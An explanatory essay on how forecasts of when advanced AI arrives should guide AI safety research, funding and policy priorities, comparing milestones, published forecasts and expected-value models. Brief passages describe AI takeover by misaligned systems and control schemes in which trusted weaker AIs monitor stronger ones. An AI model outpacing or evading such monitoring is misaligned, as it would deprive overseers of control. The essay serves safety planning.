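# How beliefs about AI timelines should shape safety strategy and research priorities

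## What AI timelines are and how a date enters a decision

AI timelines are a person's beliefs about when artificial intelligence will reach some stated milestone, such as matching human experts at every kind of mental work. They come up constantly in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing disasters. The worst of these would be an AI takeover, in which systems with goals their makers never intended gain lasting control over humanity. People in the field have to decide what to research, which laws to push for, how fast to spend money and whether to go back to university. A ten-year project is a poor choice if the decisive events are three years away, but may be an excellent one if they are thirty years away. Most of these decisions therefore depend on beliefs about the date, though people often don't spell out how.

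Nobody knows the date, and people who follow the field closely give years from 2027 to mid-century and later. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but a fair amount comes from people forecasting different events or summarizing similar beliefs with different numbers.

### Timelines to what?

Trevor Levin writes in an essay for Multiplier that sophisticated people in the field respond to talk of timelines by asking "timelines to what?" Several answers are common.

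The least demanding milestone is the Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, defines it in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group also forecasts a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places roughly where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Both tests compare an all-AI workforce with an all-human one, so AI could pass either test while the company still gained something from keeping its human staff. Full automation of AI research and development is a stricter milestone, which requires AI systems that can do all the work of building better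 AI with no human researchers.

Other milestones cover more than the work done at AI companies. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Transformative AI is AI that changes civilization drastically. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, defines it more specifically as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned (if its goals diverged from what people want) and that is at least doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. He chose this threshold because most plans need to produce results before the world reaches it.

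Critics object that Ord's threshold is so vague that people could argue for years about whether AI had crossed it. Ord agrees that it is vague but doubts that a more precise test would help planners more. If the test were "AI can replace 99% of today's fully remote jobs", a forecaster would have to worry about the last few jobs, which people might keep for reasons of legal responsibility or personal trust, and would still have to guess how the date AI passed the test relates to the deadline for making AI safe. Ord seems right about planning, but nobody could cleanly score a forecast that uses such a vague threshold.

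Two people can quote different dates without disagreeing if they have in mind different milestones that lie years apart. Suppose Ana says 2029, meaning the Automated Coder, and Ben says 2036, meaning transformative AI. Both may expect AI to take over programming in 2029, then to take several more years to master the rest of research and spread through companies and governments. Ord guesses that even a superintelligent system might need from six months to twenty years, depending on the job, to gain the experience that senior work demands.

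One person can hold both sorts of date at once. Levin reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated by March 2031. When asked about decision importance, the share of all consequential decisions about AI that falls in a given period, Greenblatt endorsed placing about 40% after 2036.

### Mode, median and interval

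A careful forecaster states any of these beliefs as a probability distribution rather than a single year. The distribution divides 100% among the possible years and perhaps "never". People summarize it in one of three ways. The mode is the most likely year. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is 50% likely to arrive. The 80% interval runs from the year by which arrival is 10% likely to the year by which it is 90% likely.

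Distributions over AI dates are lopsided because the milestone cannot arrive earlier than today but could be decades away. They peak in the near future and have a long tail to the right. In a symmetrical bell curve, the mode and the median would both be in the middle of the interval. Here, the tail makes the median later than the mode and pushes the far end of the interval out much further.

A single forecast can yield very different dates. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's distribution for when AI would be as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks had a mode of 2028, a median of 2030, and an 80% interval from 2027 to some point after 2050. He gave only a 27% chance of arrival by the end of 2028. It was therefore accurate to say both that he considered 2028 the most likely year and that he thought such AI probably wouldn't arrive by then.

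The best-known forecast in the field has the same gap. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. To prevent misunderstandings, they added a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

The tail is also long because growth in computing power and human research labor slows the further out one projects, as the AI Futures Project pointed out in a reply to a reader. Each further step of progress then takes longer, so the same uncertainty about how much progress AI needs spreads over more years. Brendan Halstead's forecast for the Automated Coder, which the AI Futures Project published in August 2026, shows this pattern. He gave a 60% chance that it would arrive by January 2030, about three and a half years away, and an 80% chance by January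 2035, five years after that.

### Forecasts in 2026

The forecasts below come from people and groups that planners often cite. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, is included because Ord uses him as an example of someone with long timelines.

| Forecaster | Date given | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | July 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
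| Ryan Greenblatt, as reported in Multiplier | Before the November METR report | Full automation of AI research and development | 25% by September 2028; 50% by March 2031 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, with Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | SAR; TED-AI | SAR likely during 2027; 35–65% for TED-AI before 2028 (range across authors), assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Ege Erdil | Cited by Ord in 2026 | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

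The rows are hard to compare even apart from their different milestones. Kokotajlo's row forecasts what he and his co-authors expect if companies go as fast as the technology allows, but a planner needs a probability that accounts for possible slowdowns. As an invented example, someone who gives SAR a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 at full speed, and sees a one-in-three chance of a slowdown long enough to push it past that year, should plan on a 40% chance.

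That row is also the newest, and its estimates changed a lot in a short time. In August Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November the whole group thought it likely in 2027. Eli Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027.

The biggest cause was a report by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Greenblatt's dates in the table are therefore probably more outdated than they look.

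It is hard to say how much one report should change anyone's view. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, far better access than outsiders usually get. But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) recounts, so almost nobody else can check the reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters should have updated months earlier, but his post *Quickly, There's No Time* still puts the probability of SAR in 2027 only a little below 50%.

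In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam doubts the forecasting method itself. He argues that forecasters rely on benchmarks of tidy tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, while real research is messier. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google. On OpenAI's real tasks, the length of job that AI could finish with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extrapolation of METR's benchmark would predict. His data include little about Anthropic, which has not released comparable figures, and METR's report covers only Anthropic, so neither refutes the other. Mother Jones found that even among people who fear an AI catastrophe, most still expect the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

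### The value of an action across dates

A planner does not have to pick a winner from that table. Expected value gives a way to use the whole distribution. For each possible date, take the probability that AI arrives then and multiply it by the good the action would do if it did. Then add up the results:

V(a) = Σ p(t) × g(a, t)

Here *a* is the action, *t* is a date, *p(t)* is the probability that AI arrives on that date, and *g(a, t)* is the good the action does if AI arrives then. Timelines supply only *p(t)*. Estimating *g(a, t)* requires knowing how long the work takes, who else is doing it, and what state the world will be in.

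A hypothetical funder can spend the same money on tests of tools that monitor today's AI systems or on setting up a programme to train new safety researchers. Every number in this example is invented, and the units of good are arbitrary.

| | AI arrives in 2028 | In 2033 | In 2045 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good done by testing tools | 10 | 4 | 2 | |
| Good done by training researchers | 0 | 6 | 10 | |
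| Belief A | 20% | 40% | 40% | Testing 4.4; training 6.4 |
| Belief B | 40% | 30% | 30% | Testing 5.8; training 4.8 |

Under belief A, testing is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4 and training is worth 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4, so she should train researchers. Under belief B, testing is worth more, so she should test tools.

Both beliefs have a median of 2033. Someone who planned only for that year would compare 6 with 4 and choose training under either belief. Under belief B that is a mistake, because it ignores the 40% chance of arrival in 2028.

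Levin works through a more lifelike case, a two-year master's degree that makes a policy worker 40% more effective per year. If AI arrives at its median date, which he sets at the end of 2033, the choice is a dead tie: seven years of ordinary work against five years at 1.4 times the effect. When he spreads the arrival date over four-year blocks instead, the degree narrowly wins. (It loses again once he allows for leverage, how much good a given effort does at different dates, which belongs among the *g* terms.)

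The *g* term for a project that finishes after AI arrives is not necessarily zero, though the table enters zero for training in 2028. Levin objects to treating the date as a deadline like this, because people will make some of the most important decisions about AI after the milestone, and a half-finished training programme might still help with those. Some actions also change the date itself. Someone campaigning for a pause in AI development cannot use one fixed set of probabilities for every option, and has to estimate how likely each date is with and without the campaign.

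If the good each action does at each date is fixed, the probabilities affect the choice only by changing which action does the most expected good. Suppose the probability not assigned to 2028 is split evenly between the two later dates. Testing and training then tie when 2028 has a probability of exactly one third, and training is better below that. Two colleagues who put 2028 at 5% and 30% should therefore both fund the training, though their estimates differ by a factor of six, while two who put it at 30% and 40% should choose different actions despite being much closer in their beliefs. If the training programme could do 12 units of good by 2028 instead of none, it would do more good than testing at every date in the table. Even a perfectly accurate forecast of the arrival date could not change the decision then, so it would not be worth paying for.

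## The argument for acting as if timelines are short

Many people in AI safety believe their work would do much more good if AI arrived soon than if it arrived late. If so, someone who thinks AI probably won't come soon may still do best by preparing for the chance that it does. Suppose she gives early arrival a 25% chance and late arrival 75%, and her work would do four times as much good in the early case. The expected value of preparing for early arrival is then 0.25 × 4 = 1, compared with 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 for late arrival, so she should prepare for early arrival.

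In November 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, whose own timelines were getting shorter, asked readers of two online forums, *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?* He suspected that he should be "systematically more inclined to act as if timelines are short", but he and his colleagues were very unsure which considerations mattered most or how they balanced out.

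People still disagree about how much to favor short timelines. Ord argued in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that planners should hold a wide distribution over dates and take all of it seriously. Ryan Greenblatt agreed about the distribution but thought most people should focus on short timelines anyway, both because he gave early arrival a high probability and because he thought effort would do more good if AI arrived early. Someone with Ord's later median could reject the first reason and still accept the second. Oscar Delaney lists considerations on both sides in *What timelines to act on* and finds the reasons for favoring early dates a bit stronger.

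### Fewer people will have worked on the problem

If AI arrives in 2028, the researchers, officials and funders who deal with it will mostly be people who already work on the problem. By 2040, many more people will have joined them. Levin, who condenses Greenblatt's reasons in Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*, expects the newcomers to include world leaders and expects existing technical and political work to have had time to produce results, so one extra person would add less than in 2028. Delaney points out that the world isn't taking a near-term intelligence explosion (a rapid run of AI systems improving AI) very seriously, so the few people who do take it seriously have outsized influence.

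This effect could be large. If each doubling of total effort on AI safety cuts the risk by the same amount, one more researcher does ten times as much good in a field of 1,000 people as in a field of 10,000.

On that assumption, though, a person's share of the total effort is what matters, and people can increase their share. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and Mia Taylor give the growth of resources as a reason to favor later dates. They estimate that the effective altruism community, which has close ties to AI safety, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by 2.1 to 6. Delaney similarly argues that many people in AI safety are junior and would be much more influential if AI came later.

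Growth in the field makes a newcomer less valuable, but it also makes some people more influential. A senior researcher who already works at full capacity loses share as the field grows, so she has the most leverage if timelines are short. A student whose influence will grow tenfold while the field grows fivefold will have twice as much leverage later.

AI safety could also become neglected again. One answer to Kokotajlo's question was that very long timelines probably include an "AI winter", a period when progress stalls and interest collapses. People might then stop thinking about AI safety, or dismiss those who had warned about it. If that happened, there might be as few safety researchers in 2045 as there are today.

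### A near future is easier to predict

A planner who assumes AI will arrive in 2028 already knows a lot about the situation. Levin's examples are the countries and companies most likely to build it, the general techniques they will use and the political leaders who will be in charge. Researchers can test safety methods on systems that probably resemble the dangerous ones, and they have colleagues inside the companies that would build those dangerous systems.

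Ord disagrees with Greenblatt about what to do but describes the facts similarly. He expects 2028 to have the same American president, the same main companies and roughly the same technology as today. By 2035, a burst financial bubble might have wiped out today's leading companies, China might have moved ahead in chips, and unemployment might have reached double digits. Research tailored to today's world could easily be useless by then.

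Greenblatt also sees a psychological benefit in acting as if timelines are short. He thinks people reason better about things that are close and concrete, which he calls operating in "near mode", because they avoid some of the biases of abstract speculation.

The weakness in this argument is that nobody has to predict 2035 today. If AI hasn't arrived by 2033, people who start work then will know which companies and techniques are leading, and they will have better theories. MacAskill and Taylor note that only in the last few years have researchers publicly analyzed some important dangers in depth, such as coups carried out with AI. Predictability is a good reason to prepare for early dates first, but it justifies neglecting later dates only for projects that must start now to be ready in time, because people working on those have to guess what conditions will be like.

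Waiting is also risky because a war or some other disaster could come before AI and take away people's ability to influence it. One of Kokotajlo's respondents treated this risk as a discount rate, which makes effort aimed at distant dates worth somewhat less.

People can predict a situation well without being able to change it. Delaney suggests that anyone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to advocates of AI safety regulation may find it more politically viable to work as if timelines are longer.

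### Early arrival is riskier

Greenblatt thinks AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe if it arrives soon. MacAskill and Taylor agree, mainly because they expect early arrival to go with a fast takeoff, in which AI capabilities grow quickly once AI does most of the work of improving AI. They give two reasons for this. First, if AI is hard to improve, it will both arrive later and improve more slowly afterwards. Second, AI could speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories, and software is the fastest route and probably the first that companies will automate.

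A fast takeoff is dangerous because many safety plans rely on trusted, weaker AI systems to keep stronger ones in check. The weaker systems can monitor the stronger ones for suspicious behavior, help train them, and secure computer systems against attack. If capabilities jump, the trusted systems may be too far behind to do any of this. Governments and companies would also have less time to notice problems and react.

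Earlier AI may be easier to align with human values. Today's systems learn first from huge amounts of human writing, and may absorb a good understanding of those values before developers train them to act on it. AI that arrives soon will probably be of this kind. A later design might learn from scratch by winning at strategy games, which MacAskill and Taylor think would make human goals much harder to teach. They still conclude that later arrival is probably safer overall.

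The risk from AI may be only modestly higher if it arrives early. In 2022 Eli Lifland opened a *Forecasting thread* asking how the risk varies with the arrival date. One forecast posted there gave a 60% chance of existential catastrophe if human-level AI arrived between 2025 and 2030, 55% for 2030–2040, 50% for 2040–2060 and 45% after that. Someone with those beliefs could hardly justify working almost entirely on early scenarios by the difference in risk alone.

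Higher risk also doesn't necessarily mean higher leverage. Delaney gives two opposing arguments, and which one applies depends on how likely a person thinks catastrophe is overall.

He calls the first "firefighting." If catastrophe is unlikely overall, much of the risk may come from AI arriving unusually early. Suppose someone puts the risk at 30% if AI arrives in the earliest fifth of her distribution and 5% otherwise. Her overall risk is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%, and six of those ten percentage points come from the earliest fifth, so she should focus on early arrival if she wants to prevent catastrophes.

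A pessimist cannot reason this way. If she puts the overall risk of catastrophe at 50%, the earliest fifth of dates could account for at most 20 of those 50 percentage points, even if arrival then made catastrophe certain. Delaney calls the opposite argument "playing to your outs", an expression from card games. A losing player should assume she will draw the card that can save her, because otherwise her choices make no difference. Similarly, someone who thinks early arrival almost guarantees disaster may do more good by preparing for later arrival, when humanity has a chance.

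Delaney refers to a "logistic success curve", which combines both arguments in one formula. The curve is S-shaped, so extra effort changes the chance of success most when that chance is near 50%, and barely changes it when it is close to 0% or 100%. If *p* is the chance of success, the gain from a small extra effort is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). The success rates below are invented.

| | Chance of success if AI comes early | If it comes late | Gain from extra effort, early | Late |
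|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 80% | 98% | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Pessimist | 2% | 30% | 0.02 | 0.21 |

Both people think early arrival is riskier, but the optimist gets about eight times as much from effort aimed at early dates, while the pessimist gets about eleven times as much from effort aimed at late ones. Greenblatt seems aware of the problem, since he says his view that riskier worlds offer more leverage depends on how high he thinks the risk is and on which interventions work best. The curve is only a model, but it shows why two people can agree that short timelines are dangerous and still disagree about whether to prioritize them.

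### Switching later is easier than switching back

Suppose AI will arrive in either three years or twelve. A researcher could spend the first three years on work that would be useful if AI comes soon, then switch to long-term work if it hasn't arrived, with nine years left to do it. Starting with long-term work would allow all twelve years for it, but nothing would be done for the early date. The first plan gives up a quarter of the long-term work to be ready in both cases.

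Delaney calls this option value. Greenblatt adds that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI comes early. MacAskill and Taylor say, for example, that research aimed at early arrival also builds a community of researchers who can later move on to other problems.

If the long-term project needs ten consecutive years, however, the researcher who switches to it after three years has only nine left, too few to finish it. Delaney concedes that some efforts, such as community building, need serial time (calendar time that extra people can't shorten) and can't be rushed at the end. International agreements may also need serial time. MacAskill and Taylor likewise warn that putting off long-term work sometimes has drawbacks.

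The example also assumes that the researcher will find out after three years which case she is in, but she may not. If in 2029 AI still seems as likely as ever to arrive within three years, she will have the same reason to put off long-term work again, and this could happen every year until AI arrives. Ord thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to go away until the events are upon us. Anyone who plans to switch to long-term work later should therefore decide in advance what would make her switch.

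One reader also challenged Greenblatt's claim that short-timeline work does little harm if AI comes late, pointing out that AI companies, including Anthropic, use the prospect of AI coming soon to justify building more advanced AI. Greenblatt's claim is more convincing for safety research than for building frontier systems.

### Levin's weighted distribution

Levin tries to quantify the whole argument. He takes the share of decision importance that Greenblatt gives to each of four periods, multiplies it by a guess about leverage for that period, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

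| Period | Decision importance | Levin's multiplier | Product | Weighted share | Weighted share if the advantage of earlier periods is halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% | 24% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% | 27% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% | 21% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% | 28% |

The products add up to 103.3, and 45 divided by 103.3 is about 44%. The multipliers therefore almost triple the weight of the period before 2029 and cut the weight of the period after 2036 by two thirds.

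These numbers rest on little evidence. Levin took them from the median answers to a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder that publishes Multiplier. The survey asked a slightly different question, and he says he repurposed the answers crudely. He admits the numbers could be totally wrong, though he finds the arguments for a bigger gap about as good as those for a smaller one.

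Halving every multiplier would leave the weights unchanged, because they depend only on the ratios between multipliers. The last column of the table instead halves the advantage of earlier periods, so that work before 2029 does 1.5 times as much good as work in 2029–2036, rather than three times as much, and work in those middle years does 1.5 times as much as work after 2036. The weight on the period before 2029 falls from 44% to 24%, and the period after 2036 becomes the most important of the four. If only the multiplier of 3 is halved, the earliest period gets 28%.

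The earliest period outweighs the latest one only if effort does more than about 2.7 times (40 ÷ 15) as much good in the earliest period. Levin's numbers imply a ratio of nine, while the halved version implies 2.25, which is slightly too low. Most of the dispute over his result is about whether the true ratio is closer to two or to nine, and that can't be determined from a repurposed survey.

Levin also applies his multipliers to Greenblatt's percentages, which are about when people make decisions, but most of the reasons for extra leverage depend on when AI arrives. If companies fully automate AI research in 2028, many crucial decisions will fall in 2029–2032, with few people ready to make them. Levin gives those decisions a multiplier of 1, yet he triples the weight of decisions made in 2028 even if AI turns out to be fifteen years away. Fixing this would require a separate set of decision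 weights for each arrival date, and nobody has published those.

### MacAskill and Taylor's counter-model

Levin's reasons all concern how much a person can reduce the risk. MacAskill and Taylor argue that the calculation should also include how much preventing an AI takeover is worth. It is worth more if humanity would go on to do something good with its future, and the prospects for that may also depend on when AI arrives.

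They separate two ways of doing good:

Takeover impact = reduction in the chance of AI takeover × value of the future if there is no takeover

Trajectory impact = chance that there is no takeover × improvement in the value of the future if there is none

Someone who builds a tool for catching deceptive AI systems mainly seeks takeover impact, while someone who tries to stop a small group from using obedient AI to seize power seeks trajectory impact. Plenty of work has both kinds of impact, but MacAskill and Taylor treat them separately to keep the calculation simple.

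They then compare three scenarios, in which full automation of AI research and development arrives by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely develops transformative AI first. Progress afterwards is fast and comes mostly from software. Governments have made little use of AI and have signed no binding international agreements about it. The AI safety community is fairly rich from its investments in AI companies, but doesn't have time to spend most of the money well.

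In the 2035 scenario, the United States is probably still ahead, but China has a substantial chance of leading, especially if it can make its own advanced chips. The leading developer could be a newer company or a government project. The world has had about a decade to get used to AI at least as capable as today's.

By 2045, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead. Takeoff is probably slower, so people may get to use a lot of human-level AI labor before anything much more capable exists. The safety community has had twenty more years to learn and save, though it may have little influence if the important work has moved to China.

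To estimate the value of the future in each scenario, MacAskill and Taylor assume that nearly all the expected value lies in the chance of a "near-best" future. They multiply four probabilities, all of which assume no AI takeover. Each also assumes that the world has passed the tests above it in the table:

- Humanity avoids extreme concentration of power, in which fewer than 20 people control roughly all of the world's resources.
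- It avoids other catastrophes, chiefly war and engineered pandemics.
- Enough people have power whose values would lead them to a near-best future after good reflection.
- Those people don't lock in their values too early or fall for corrupting ideas, and manage to strike bargains with people who have different values.

They include a fifth factor for everything else but set it to 1 in every scenario, so it has no effect. The last row below gives the products recalculated from their printed factors.

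| | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good-enough values in power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
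| Value of the future | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

For Taylor's 2035 scenario, the product is 0.80 × 0.96 × 0.65 × 0.55 = 0.275, about 1.3 times her figure for 2027. MacAskill's ratio is a little over 1.5. Taylor and MacAskill summarise these ratios by saying that the future is worth 30–50% more if AI comes in 2035 than in 2027.

Taylor's factors for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not the 0.14 given in the note, so her 2035 future is worth 1.75 times her 2045 future rather than 1.93 times. MacAskill's 2045 product is also slightly off, at 0.042 instead of 0.043. Correcting these errors doesn't change the ranking. For both of them, 2035 is still best and 2027 still beats 2045, though only narrowly for MacAskill. The errors don't affect the comparison between 2027 and 2035, which matters most for the argument about short timelines.

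Taylor's estimates for concentration of power show why the middle date, 2035, does best. For 2027, she gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate everyone else, and China 10%. She puts the risk of extreme concentration at 22% if the United States dominates and 50% if China does, so the total risk is 0.85 × 22% + 0.10 × 50%, or about 24%. For 2035, she lowers the American risk to 10%, because she expects a slower takeoff and better-prepared institutions, but raises China's chance of dominating to 30%. The total falls to about 20%. For 2045, she puts China's chance at 50%, which more than cancels any further drop in the American risk.

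The low value of the 2045 scenario therefore depends heavily on a forecast about China. MacAskill and Taylor support the forecast by arguing that China may learn to make advanced chips and may be better than the United States at expanding industrial production quickly. But they say little to justify the particular odds, and someone who expects the American lead to last would value late arrival more highly.

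Concentration of power accounts for only a 5% difference between 2027 and 2035 in Taylor's table and 8% in MacAskill's. Almost all the rest of the gap comes from the two factors about values, reflection and bargaining, which are the hardest to estimate. Without them, the 2035 future would be worth only 4–6% more than the 2027 one. Taylor describes her numbers for both as "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he feels particularly unconfident about his number for reflection and bargaining.

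Both authors warn readers not to rely on the results. They had expected late arrival to rank best, because early arrival seemed so chaotic, and changed their minds partly after thinking about China. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. They consider the structure of the calculation their main contribution, and it is sound even if one disagrees with the numbers.

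### What the counter-model recommends

Given the 30–50% figure, a person who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to cut it by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do equal good. MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that researchers and policymakers who know the field well and can start immediately would have that much more effect in the 2027 scenario, and recommend that they focus on early dates. They think funders should aim closer to 2035.

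This is less of a disagreement with Levin than the title of their note suggests. If his multiplier of 3 is a fair guess at how much more a person can reduce risk when AI comes early, dividing it by 1.3 to 1.5 still leaves early dates with at least twice the leverage. The difference in the value of the future is too small on its own to reverse the conclusion for this kind of work, so a critic would have to show that people can't reduce the risk much more in the early case.

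Improving humanity's long-term trajectory has value only if humanity avoids AI takeover, so the expected value of trajectory impact is proportional to the chance of avoiding takeover. For example, if that chance were 60% when AI comes early and 80% when it comes late, the same improvement would be worth a third more in the late case.

MacAskill and Taylor are unsure whether people could make a bigger improvement on short timelines or long ones. By 2045, people would understand the problems better and have more money, but they might have lost their influence over whoever was building AI. Many people who worry about neglected questions, such as whether AI systems can have experiences that matter morally, now work at or with the leading companies. They would probably find it harder to be heard in a government project, and harder still in a Chinese one. Since neither consideration is decisive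 and the odds of survival are better on longer timelines, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend that people doing trajectory work focus on dates like 2045.

Greenblatt says he is most sympathetic to this counterargument. It would defeat his advice if a large fraction of the field's work should go towards better futures and if that work has more leverage when AI comes late. He currently rejects both claims but says he is very uncertain.

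MacAskill's numbers help explain why he might put more weight on trajectory work. Even if AI comes in 2035 and doesn't take over, he puts the value of the future at only 0.068, on a scale where a near-best future is 1. That leaves far more room for improvement than Taylor's 0.275. The difference matters a lot to someone choosing between preventing takeover and improving what comes after, but it doesn't affect which date is best for preventing takeover, because that depends only on the ratios between dates.

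### How far to shift

People who can already do useful work to prevent AI takeover have a good case for giving early dates more weight than their probability would justify. The case is weaker for people whose influence will grow a lot, and for work on what happens if there is no takeover. Someone who thinks early arrival means almost certain disaster may even have reason to give early dates less weight than their probability would justify.

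Delaney suggests acting on the 30th percentile of one's timelines, the date by which AI is 30% likely to have arrived. How much earlier this is than the median depends on the distribution. Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast for AI that matches top experts had a median of 2030 and a 30th percentile of about 2029. Ord gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, and his median is 2038. A straight line between those two points puts his 30th percentile in about 2033. The rule would make Kokotajlo's planning date about one year earlier and Ord's about five years earlier, and neither would plan only for the next two years.

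Delaney calls his rule very simplistic because, in theory, people should weigh the effects of their actions at every possible date. Levin's figures show how much a single early date would leave out, since 56% of the weight falls after 2028 even with his original multipliers, and 76% does when the advantage of earlier periods is halved.

The case for shifting to short-timeline work also weakens as more people do it. Levin isn't sure the field's current mix of work differs much from what his weighted numbers imply, and Ord worries that the field may already be betting on early arrival rather than just insuring against it. If enough people have already shifted, long-term work is now more neglected than short-timeline work, and the next person may do more good by choosing it, even if she accepts Greenblatt's whole argument about leverage.

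## Spreading effort across possible arrival dates

A person who gives the most weight to one arrival date may do best by working only on projects suited to that date. A whole community should almost never do this, because thousands of people preparing for the same date would soon run out of good projects.

### The case for broad timelines

In a March 2026 essay, Ord argues that nearly everyone should spread their probability over a wide range of years, rather than treat timelines as a debate that either the short side or the long side will win. One reason is that informed people, including AI researchers, economists and psychologists, have disagreed for so long, and no single person can judge all their evidence well. Anyone who allows only a few possible years has to treat many of these people as almost certainly wrong. Yet when two equally informed people disagree, each should expect the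 other to be closer to the truth about half the time.

Suppose one expert gives AI an 80% chance of arriving by 2032 and another gives it 20%. Someone who can't tell which expert knows more should estimate about 50%, which leaves plenty of probability on both sides of 2032.

Ord also points out that individual forecasters are very unsure. In July 2026 Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran from nine months to fourteen years away, so the far end was almost twenty times as distant as the near end. The ratio for Ord's own interval is more than thirty. Even the AI Futures Project's November forecasts, which are much earlier, give a substantial chance that TED-AI will arrive after 2027.

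Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord for 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, was wary of relying on these intervals. He suspected that some forecasters had modeled the fast scenarios in detail and given the late years much less thought. A late date could also mean that the technology is hard to build or that a war has destroyed civilization, which call for very different preparations. Ord replied that planners should care when AI will exist, whatever the reason for a delay, since a moratorium also gives alignment researchers more time. This doesn't fully answer Wiblin, because if forecasters gave the late years little thought, the late end of their intervals is poor evidence of how much effort 2045 deserves.

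A broad distribution doesn't determine a plan either. In a comment on Ord's essay, Greenblatt says that deferring to other experts widens his distribution a bit, makes his median later, and raises his probability of very short timelines. He doesn't think the overall effect matters much.

Ord worries that policymakers will misuse the uncertainty. A minister who hears that AI could arrive in two years or twenty may pick whichever date suits her, since experts find both credible. Ord compares her to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The mayor needs an evacuation plan now in case the eruption comes within a year, when there may be no time to build anything, and should also start on earthworks that could divert the lava in case it comes after ten.

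Ord also warns the minister against waiting for the uncertainty to clear up, because by then she will have few options left, most of them blunt.

### Hedging, betting and regret

Ord wants governments, universities and civil society to hedge against early arrival by giving it somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared then. But he objects to a "full-on unhedged bet" on early arrival, which would mean neglecting the movements and treaties that people could have built if AI came late.

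A financial hedge usually gives up some expected profit in exchange for safety. Hedging against early AI need not reduce the expected good done, because work aimed at early arrival may do more good than work aimed at later dates. More hedging would reduce it if early dates already got so much effort that the next person would do more good elsewhere.

Ord thinks many people go wrong by trying to avoid regret. He imagines spending three and a half years writing a book, only for transformative AI to arrive while the publisher is typesetting it. He would feel awful, but that wouldn't show he had chosen badly given what he knew at the start. He says no textbook on rationality tells people to decide by asking whether they might end up feeling like a "chump".

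Decision theorists have a formal rule of this kind, called minimax regret. The planner works out how far each option would fall short of the best one at each date, then picks the option whose worst shortfall is smallest. In the earlier funder example, training researchers does 10 units less good than testing tools if AI arrives in 2028, and testing tools does 8 units less good than training researchers if it arrives in 2045. Under minimax regret, the funder should therefore test tools, even if she gives 2028 only a 1% chance. Because the rule ignores probabilities, it is a bad one for anyone who trusts her own estimates of them.

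### How diminishing returns spread the effort

Levin's weights from the previous section, which combine decision importance with leverage, are 44% for the period before 2029, 24% for 2029–2032, 19% for 2033–2036 and 13% for later years. If a community of 100 researchers accepts these weights, and each extra researcher adds as much as the one before, all 100 should prepare for the period before 2029, because moving anyone to a later period would lose more than it gained.

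In practice the first few people take the best projects, and later ones add less. The community then has to maximize

Σ w × f(x)

where *w* is a period's weight, *x* is its share of the effort and *f(x)* is the good that a share of that size does before weighting. At the best split, one more researcher would add the same weighted good in every period. If she would add more in one than in another, someone should move.

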